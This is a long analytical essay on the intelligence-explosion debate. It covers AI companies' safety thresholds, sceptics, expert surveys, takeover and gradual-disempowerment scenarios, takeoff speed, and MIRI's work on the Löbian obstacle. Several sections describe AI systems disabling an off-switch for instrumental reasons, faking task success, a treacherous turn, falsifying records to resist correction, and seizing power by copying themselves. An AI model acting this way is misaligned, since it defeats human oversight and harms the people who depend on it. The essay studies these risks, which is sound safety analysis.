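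No one has proved whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved in polynomial time. Fortnow believes the answer is no and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. Fortnow's own past expectations support the reader a little. In 2022 he thought the field was a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits he hadn't imagined that models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

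The refutation removes an assumption behind Dietterich's objection but doesn't make any machine more capable. The objection already had a bigger weakness in 2015, because it relied on how much computation the worst cases need. In 2006 a team found the shortest tour of 85,900 points and proved that no tour was shorter, although the worst-case estimate for a problem of that size is an impractical amount of computation. Their software succeeded by using the problem's structure. Humans can't solve the worst cases either, so a machine could far surpass human ability while still needing exponential time for those cases.

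The remaining question is whether machines can keep finding useful structure. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that an AI can find deep structure that specialists had missed for decades, but that structure is useless in practice.

### Who gives the next machine its resources?

Dietterich trusted limits on autonomy and resources. Those limits now depend largely on AI companies' own safety frameworks, in which a company defines a dangerous level of capability and says what it will do when a model reaches it. Several include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached "High" if it helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)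 still treats self-improvement as a tracked danger, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has redefined it several times. The 24 February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The distinction matters because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

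It has been hard to tell when a model crosses the threshold. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

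Meeting the threshold doesn't mean an intelligence explosion has begun, since the pace of research can double once even if the returns parameter is below one. The threshold is still a reasonable place for an alarm, because a company that waited for proof of sustained acceleration would have very little time left to act.

The response to the alarm has weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped this as a unilateral commitment. One executive told *TIME* that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

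Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. It was unsure from its tests whether models had crossed important thresholds, so it could not make a strong public case for collective action. Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

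Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, in which case it will wait until it can do the same. Neither promise is likely to apply soon in the close race of late 2026. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that right. The February policy's plans for a model that crosses the research threshold include better security, central logs of all critical development work, closer study of the model's behaviour and outside review.

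Dietterich was right that engineers can limit the resources a new system can use. A laboratory can refuse to give a model more chips, and people still decide what the next large training run will be. But he treated the limit as a technical matter, and whether a company wants to apply it depends on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's explanation is a commercial version of Good's late fear about international competition. If competition already leads companies to give AI systems more resources, a devious AI doesn't have to persuade them to.

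### Scepticism from inside the field

Others in AAAI had expressed similar doubts before Dietterich. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, convened a panel of leading AI scientists on the long-term future of the field. Its interim report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted a better definition of an explosion before discussing it further, and the group supported more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The panel met privately and published little of its reasoning, so the report is more useful for learning what senior researchers believed than for judging whether they were right.

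Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) set out a fuller position in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the magazine of the main professional society for computing. They repeated the complexity objection but admitted that nobody had studied the question formally, and that a system designing its own improvements might still make "significant jumps" in ability. They also pointed out that an autonomous system controlling weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesize biological molecules could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

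They asked computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer risks:

- Bugs, including the difficulty of guaranteeing that a system which learned from data will behave properly in situations it has never met.
- Cyberattacks, including attackers who tamper with training data or with the goals that developers write into a system.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for systems that follow an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour.
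- Shared control between people and machines. Pilots who take over suddenly from an autopilot have sometimes misunderstood the situation and crashed.
- Effects on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. This weakens the contrast between near and distant risks, since a researcher who got a self-driving car to understand what its passenger meant would also be working on the distant problem. They wanted scholars to keep studying loss of control even if the risk was very small and far away. Their position differed from Bostrom's mostly in emphasis and was much closer to his than the newspapers of the time suggested. Kate Crawford, who studied AI's effects on society, was more critical. She argued in 2016 that talk of superintelligence distracted people from the harm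 AI was already doing.

### Was it too early to worry?

Other researchers thought the discussion was premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that overpopulation might be a problem there one day, but that nobody could work on it usefully yet because nobody had landed there.

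The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in late 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people mistook real progress in one narrow part of AI for progress towards a mind with its own intentions. He described this error more carefully in a 2017 essay on predicting the future of AI. When a person can label a photograph of people playing frisbee, we rightly assume that the person also knows what a frisbee is and whether it is safe to eat. A program that produced the same label in 2017 might have no information about either. Brooks also expected less capable and less hostile machines to come long before any dangerous superintelligence, which would give people time to adapt. Christiano soon argued for a gradual takeoff on similar grounds, but found the prospect much less reassuring.

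Stuart Russell answered the argument about timing with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of the neutron chain reaction, the central idea for releasing the power that Rutherford had in effect said would never be available. Russell also replied directly to Ng, comparing AI companies' heavy spending to a project to send people to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe when they arrived.

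The story shows that an expert's confidence that something is impossible can be nearly worthless, even the day before the breakthrough. It shows less about how long the remaining work will take. Szilard had an idea but no suitable element, and the ones he tried failed. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Fermi's reactor first ran four years later. Russell also chose a case in which the expert was wrong, and people seldom retell the many cases in which experts rightly dismissed a promised source of energy.

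But even on a long timetable, early work makes sense if there is a reasonable chance that safety will take longer to work out than people will have once the danger is obvious. Brundage noticed that many articles of the time missed this point because they tried to refute Bostrom by listing what AI couldn't yet do. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna answered several of the same sceptical arguments in 2015. Ng's comparison has aged badly, since eleven years later AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory and the people working on its safety complain of too little time. Nobody can yet check Brooks's prediction, which was about centuries, but his confidence in it looks hard to defend.

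### What the surveys found

Both sides claimed that most experts agreed with them, and several people tried to find out. Their questions differed as much as their answers.

| Survey | Sample | Replies | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | By what year is there a 50% chance of machines that do most human jobs as well as a typical person? | Median 2040, or 2050 among the most-cited authors |
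| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of AAAI | 80 of 193 (41%) | When will we achieve superintelligence? | Within 10 years: 0%; 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | When is there a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 (about 15%) | The same | 2047 |

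Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom also asked how long it would take to get from human-level machines to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would take less than two years and a 75% chance of less than thirty. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, giving 5% and 50%. So the typical respondent expected superintelligence to follow eventually, but thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

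Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted these figures. Many of the replies came from people at specialised conferences, who were likely to take general AI seriously, and only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had answered. He asked AAAI's Fellows, an honorary group of senior researchers, his own question and reported the result in *MIT Technology Review*. The headline was that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

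Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A person can expect it in forty years and still be very worried. The answer "more than 25 years" also groups someone who expects it in 2045 with someone who expects it in 2500. Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the two surveys hardly conflict. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050. That was 34 years away when Etzioni ran his survey, and he asked about superintelligence, which is more advanced. Still, his figures show that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, and that a quarter of those who answered thought it would never come.

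In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed a broader group and asked directly about danger. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, on the scale of human extinction. That falls between the consensus of alarm that some of Bostrom's readers imagined and the dismissal in Etzioni's headline.

The dates they predicted deserve less trust. Their answers implied a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Respondents also expected machines to need more than forty years to produce publishable mathematics, which in fact took about ten, and more than eighty to replace AI researchers. The eighty-year forecast matters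 most here because an intelligence explosion depends on machines doing AI research, and the experts put that job among the last that machines would learn.

Some of the survey's respondents also rated how likely the explosion argument was to be broadly correct. The argument they read was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback might make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, about half gave it at least an even chance, and about three in ten called it likely or very likely. The proportions were almost the same in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, even though respondents now expected human-level machines fourteen years sooner.

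## Is advanced AI dangerous without an intelligence explosion?

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that she expected general AI to be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thought an explosion relatively likely, though not inevitable. She rejected the argument, which sceptics often made, that there was little to fear from advanced AI because an explosion was unlikely.

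The sceptics' reasoning is invalid because ruling out one source of danger doesn't rule out others, just as a house with no gas supply can still catch fire. But their conclusion could still be true, so Krakovna also had to say where the danger would come from, and she gave six grounds for expecting it.

### Which dangers need human-level AI?

Four of the six already apply to systems well below the human level. The simplest is human incentives. Companies, governments and researchers gain money or prestige by building the most powerful AI they can, as fast as they can. Krakovna saw no reason for them to stop at human ability, because a computer can have more memory than a brain and run faster. People make the improvements, so the machine doesn't have to improve itself. Incentives alone don't make AI dangerous, though, since people also have incentives to build faster aircraft.

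Systems can also do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Krakovna's example is an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. To design one on a configurable circuit board, they used a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many designs, keeps the best and varies them. The algorithm produced a makeshift radio, which picked up a signal from nearby computers and used it to make the required pattern. The circuit passed the test but would have been useless in a room without computers. The algorithm had no built-in information about radios, so this kind of failure doesn't need anything close to human intelligence.

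The difficulty of specifying human values is a broader version of this problem. Krakovna cited Stuart Russell's point that if an objective leaves out something people care about, a system that optimises it is likely to push the missing thing to an extreme. Suppose a delivery company's software minimises costs and saves a penny for every minute it adds to a driver's shift. If its objective doesn't include rest, the software will assign the longest shift it can, because nothing counts against another minute. Developers have commercial reasons to fix obvious omissions, but Krakovna doubted that such fixes would be enough for general AI.

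Existing software is also hard to contain. Computer viruses copy themselves onto thousands of machines, and a system that could do the same might be impossible to shut down. Krakovna wanted developers to keep any system close to general AI off the internet, but she expected many researchers to skip such inconvenient precautions. Companies now routinely connect their best models to the internet because customers want them to search and act there.

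The other two grounds apply only to more capable systems. Convergent instrumental goals are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the same objective. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if left alone, and its operators have a 20% chance of switching it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it disables the switch, its chance rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. To act on this calculation, the system must know that it has operators, predict what they will do and carry out a plan. That takes far more ability than the radio circuit had, but not human-level ability at everything.

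A system could also understand human values perfectly without adopting them, although better understanding makes them easier to specify. Krakovna compares this with people, who understand what evolution selected them for and still eat sugar because it tastes good. Understanding people this well takes considerable ability, though today's language models can already describe human values in some detail.

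Krakovna lists these dangers separately, but a catastrophe would probably need most of them together. Incentives lead people to build a powerful system, a faulty objective or faulty training gives it the wrong goal, that goal gives it a reason to resist correction, and weak containment lets it resist. None of these steps is an intelligence explosion. Krakovna didn't estimate how likely the whole sequence was, and referred readers to Jacob Steinhardt for a more technical account.

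### Taking power without a fast takeoff

Krakovna said little about how a system only somewhat more capable than people could defeat them, a question Sotala (2016) took up in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. A fast takeoff would be sufficient for one, but Sotala argued that it isn't necessary. An AI might need only one offensive ability that overwhelms human defences, together with moderate skill at production and logistics. His example is biological warfare, where defenders have to stop every attack because a single success is enough. If a small lead in one crucial area is sufficient, it may not matter whether self-improvement runs into diminishing returns.

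Sotala also described limits on such an AI. If it depended on power stations that people run, it couldn't destroy the economy without destroying itself, though a reader replied that this protection weakens as people automate more of their infrastructure. The AI's goals matter too, since one that cared about the happiness of living people would avoid plans that killed many of them and would need subtler skills. Sotala's scenario depends on an area where attack is clearly easier than defence. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on the attacker's advantages, but Schneier adds that society still mostly wins against attackers.

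In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik expected AI to change society gradually. He still thought a human-level AI might take over human infrastructure by copying itself across the internet, and he found this more plausible than rapid self-improvement. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo used historical analogies to argue that one project could win even in a slow takeoff, but he later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake.

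In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) argued that AI could gain a decisive advantage before or after an intelligence explosion began. An explosion would begin once AI was sufficiently better than people at building AI, and a decisive advantage would come once it was sufficiently better at gaining power. Because AI was then poor at programming AI, Mennen thought the task might prove unusually hard for machines. If so, a system could find an overlooked weakness in human defences before any explosion began.

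That possibility looks less likely now that programming is one of AI's strongest skills. AI will therefore probably transform AI research before any system can seize power. But Mennen's order is still possible, because research can speed up without the returns needed for an explosion.

### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system attacking them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. Machine learning is good at finding, by trial and error, whatever improves a measured result, so it will widen this gap. Police systems might eventually reduce reports by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became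 too complex to understand, people would need AI to do this, and would judge that AI by yet another measure. Many people really would be getting richer, so even experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

Christiano then adds the risk of systems that try to increase their own influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well because being helpful is a good way to gain trust. Tests for good behaviour could therefore favour the systems that are best at appearing good. These systems might remain useful for years, until people depended on them so much that they couldn't recover if many failed at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the result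 to delegating work to 100 billion employees. People couldn't then reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

This scenario requires AI that outperforms people at much of the work of running society, but not a sudden jump. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely and expects it to build up over years, so the scenario isn't strictly a future without one. He wrote that faster progress would make these problems worse. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected essentially the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

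In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that doesn't require AI systems to seek power together. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose to those that don't. Workers then lose income, and with it their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI companies can use their growing wealth to shape the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

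People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose they start with 95% of all income and AI-run businesses with 5%, and that human income grows by 2% a year and AI income by 20%. After forty years people are more than twice as rich but receive less than 3% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities. They don't think aligning each system would be enough to prevent this, because even systems that did what their designers intended could produce it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

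The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios portray people as too passive. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. In practice people organise and fight back, and Jedlička expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives. He is right that society is unlikely to decline without resistance. But the resistance has to succeed, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would still disadvantage whichever company or country gave up AI first.

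### What difference does speed make?

Krakovna doubted that progress without an explosion would be slow enough for humans to stay in control, as some people believed. Governments and universities respond slowly, so AI that took months or even years to reach or pass human level might still arrive too quickly for them. However, slower progress would give people more chances to correct a mistake.

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of public services and tells it to minimise complaints, which it can do without solving residents' problems. The system's capability doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level. After three doublings it makes the complaints form so tedious that many people give up. After six it can falsify the records, and after nine it can prevent officials from changing its instructions or switching it off. Officials inspect it every three months and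 need another three months to design and test a correction.

| | Improvement over ten years | Improvement over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling | One year | One day |
| Growth in capability between inspections | 19% | Up to about a thousandfold |
| Time from the tedious form to the ability to resist correction | Six years | Six days |
| Corrections that officials can try in that time | Up to 24 | None |

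In the slow case, officials can change the objective, see what happens and try again. They can also use earlier versions of the system to help check later ones. In the fast case, the process will probably be over before the next inspection. This is why Sotala thought a fast takeoff would make it so important to get an AI's values right at the first attempt.

Ten years give people time to learn, but they don't guarantee success. If officials start counting complaints through a telephone survey, the system may learn to manipulate the survey. The city may also come to depend on the system. By the ninth year it may have dismissed everyone who used to do the work, so that switching the system off would be very expensive even while it was still possible.

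Unlike Krakovna, Mennen concluded that early research should focus disproportionately on explosions. Without an explosion, Mennen argued, an AI would exceed human abilities by less, so people would have a better chance of seeing the danger coming and containing it, and could leave more of the work until later. This advice is reasonable if the danger is an AI that tries to seize power, but it fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because there may be no moment when everyone agrees that the danger has arrived.

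### Did the classic arguments depend on a sudden jump?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought that gradual progress weakened the original case for concern much more than its supporters admitted. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), he said that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about accidents tended to assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI changes the world little until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly human abilities. Garfinkel distinguished this jump from the later one to superintelligence, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had defended at much greater length. He thought there was less than a 10% chance of a jump as large as the one in the classic arguments.

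Without a sudden jump in AI capability, Garfinkel expected weaker systems to show the same faults before stronger ones did. In one simulation, a robotic gripper had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Developers could test remedies on systems like this. Garfinkel gave a similar answer to the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If millions of systems were in use, he thought, some would try to deceive people too early and get caught.

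He also rejected the inference that because most possible goals are dangerous, the AI people build will probably be dangerous. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include an open one, but engineers don't choose a combination at random. A company also couldn't sell a cleaning robot that it had rewarded only for removing dust, because the robot would rip open the sofa cushions during training. The company would have to get better at giving the robot the right goals before it had a useful product. This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the off-switch example, which applies whatever goal a system has, unless its designers have made it accept being stopped.

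Garfinkel's estimate of the risk from such accidents fell roughly tenfold. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He still supported more work on AI safety. He compared the classic arguments to a proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, which a reader shouldn't rely on even though the theorem may be true. He found that the safety researchers he spoke to mostly didn't disagree much, and he thought the classic arguments influenced career choices more than research.

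A video response, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*, objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised don't appear in *Superintelligence*. His readers raised more important difficulties. One asked whether several misaligned systems would be any safer than one. Garfinkel agreed that they could still be an existential risk, just as gorillas can't rely on wars between humans to protect them. He thought gradual progress helps mainly by giving people warnings and practice, and much less by dividing power among many systems.

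The same reader suggested that a system might look aligned throughout training and go wrong only when it became more powerful than people, a situation that no training environment can reproduce. Garfinkel replied that developers would see smaller failures first, because they would train countless systems of intermediate ability over several years. But Christiano had already pointed out that if developers are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

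Another reader worried that developers might know what goals they wanted an AI to have but only have methods that produced different ones. Garfinkel answered that no sane person would knowingly release such a system, since nobody gains from destroying themselves. This argument is convincing when the danger is obvious, but when the danger is uncertain, each company can decide that its own system is probably safe enough and that its rivals will go ahead anyway. Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2026 for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

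Progress up to 2025 was gradual, as Garfinkel expected. People used flawed but valuable systems for years before AI did much AI research, and had many chances to study their failures. They may have less time to do so in the next few years. Garfinkel thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that technological and economic change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that this shift, if it happened, would take two years or less. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models recently began improving about twice as fast doesn't refute this, since one doubling is far from a radical acceleration. But if the pace keeps doubling, Garfinkel's reassurances will be much less convincing, as he said they would be if progress were less gradual.

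## How did self-improvement shape MIRI's research?

MIRI's researchers expected that an advanced AI would take over from engineers the work of testing and improving AI systems, and would rewrite itself many times, until people could no longer check the result. In the early 2010s this expectation led the institute into mathematical logic and to the question of what would give a machine good reason to rely on a successor more intelligent than itself. Few AI researchers regarded that question as part of their field.

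### Why rewriting seemed to call for proof

A system can learn a new fact without changing its goals, but if it rewrites the code behind its decisions, it may accidentally change the goals of every later version. Yudkowsky called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" in an October 2013 meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting an AI's goals, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Yudkowsky had imagined perhaps a billion rewrites. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving that many, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred billion, which nobody could establish by testing. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proofs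 so that each rewrite wouldn't add an independent risk, not so that he could feel absolutely safe. If a system proves once that every rewrite of a certain kind preserves its goals, the main remaining risk is a false assumption in the proof, and that risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

Yudkowsky accepted statistical tests within their limits. If someone draws 1,000 balls at random from a barrel and none is faulty, the next one will probably be fine too. But a superintelligence can do things that no earlier version could, so it is not like another ball from the same barrel. In his example, an AI has the goal of making people smile, and at first it can do this only by making them happy. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to cover the world with pictures of smiling faces, which achieves its goal better than making people happy did.

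He also thought a system was less likely to notice a fault in its goals than a fault in its beliefs. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions and have reason to correct itself. If its goals change slightly, its predictions can stay as good as before.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted safety designed in from the start, and was pessimistic about adding it to a finished system. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the problem to autopilot software, for which engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He guessed that the easiest route to general AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which would have no such guarantees.

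### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent called A operates the gates of a dam. It may open a gate only after finding a proof that the town downstream will stay dry. The proof has to be in T, a formal theory with fixed axioms and rules, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A is considering handing over to B, a faster agent with the same rule and the same theory. B will consider thousands of gate openings that A has never examined. To approve B, A would like to reason as follows:

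1. B opens a gate only if T proves that the opening is safe. (A can establish this by inspecting B's code.)
2. If T proves that an opening is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every opening B makes will be safe.

A person who trusts T accepts the second step, but A has to prove it in T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T proves "if T proves p, then p" only for statements p that T already proves, a result now called Löb's theorem. If T could prove the second step for every opening, it would also prove that every opening was safe, including opening all the gates during a flood.

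The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let p be "opening gate 7 is safe", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then p".

1. Suppose T proves L. A computer can check that proof, and T is strong enough to describe the check, so T also proves "T proves L". Putting the two together gives a proof of p in T.
2. T is strong enough to reproduce the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves p".
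3. Now assume that T also proves "if T proves p, then p", as A wants.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves "if T proves L, then p". But this is just what L says, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves p.

This argument doesn't depend on the gate, the water or the town. Replacing p with "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

A could still look for a separate proof that each of B's possible actions is safe, but then it would be doing B's thinking in advance, and B would be pointless. An agent that could work out everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. A therefore has to reason about B in general terms, but Löb's theorem blocks the most obvious way of doing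 so, a problem MIRI called the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle is a fault in a simple model of a self-improving agent, and it doesn't imply that real AI systems can't improve themselves. People design successors to their own machines without proving that their own reasoning is sound. MIRI worried that nobody could describe precisely what a machine should do instead of relying on such a proof.

### Ways round it and their costs

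The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor using T₉, which can approve one using T₈. After ten successors, the agent is using T₀ and can't approve another. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

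The weaker theories also prove less. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The theory one level up can prove it for all heights. So a system meant to improve itself would instead get a little worse at mathematics with each generation.

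Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors as strong as themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent "tiling" itself, like a pattern of identical tiles. One of their solutions uses an endless series of theories, each of which relies on the next. To avoid a contradiction, a theory may do this only under a condition that it can prove in each case but not in general. The agent then never runs out of successors, but it also concludes that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

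Another solution gives the agent a number k whose value it can't learn. While k is above zero, the agent can approve a successor for k − 1 further steps. Mathematicians outside the system can make k as large as they like, but it isn't clear what k would correspond to in a real machine. These solutions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, though nobody would want to build either agent.

Christiano proposed replacing proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists him as an author with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The starting point is a puzzle about a sentence such as "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". If the system assigns it 20%, the sentence is true and should have a higher probability, but at 40% it is false and should have a lower one.

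Christiano proposed letting the system know its own probabilities very precisely but not exactly. For example, it might assign a statement a probability of about 30% and be certain that the figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but not know which side of 30% it is on. In general, if the probability of a statement lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's account of the work, describes how the group spent a week disproving one version after another, until one that might work turned up a day after the workshop was due to end.

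The result attracted prominent mathematicians, but it was still far from a self-improving machine. The group had proved that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and Yudkowsky wrote that they had not yet shown whether this solved the problem of successors. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later showed a further limit. A system that obeys Christiano's principle must assign probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are consistent with one another and also obey a closely related principle, even though its designers can know that the claim is true.

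After MIRI's first efforts on the problem, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this point to sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) would preserve their properties over time.

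### The 2014 agenda

By the end of 2014 self-improvement was only part of a wider research programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it on 23 December. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, wanted an AI that would reliably pursue the goals people gave it, have beneficial goals, and let its programmers correct their mistakes. They proposed six topics:

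- **Realistic world models.** Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real AI runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to understand. It may also have to pursue a goal such as making diamonds after its picture of physics has changed.
- **Decision theory.** A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it isn't obvious what "would have happened" if it had taken another. This matters when a program faces an exact copy of itself, since the copy will make the same choice.
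- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent may know all the rules of a calculation without having time to find the answer, and it still needs sensible probabilities for the possible answers.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent has to reason about successors that are more intelligent than itself.
- **Error tolerance.** An agent should accept correction. One simplified problem is to design goals that make a machine shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to prevent people from pressing it.
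- **Value learning.** People can't write down everything they want, so an AI has to learn it from them.

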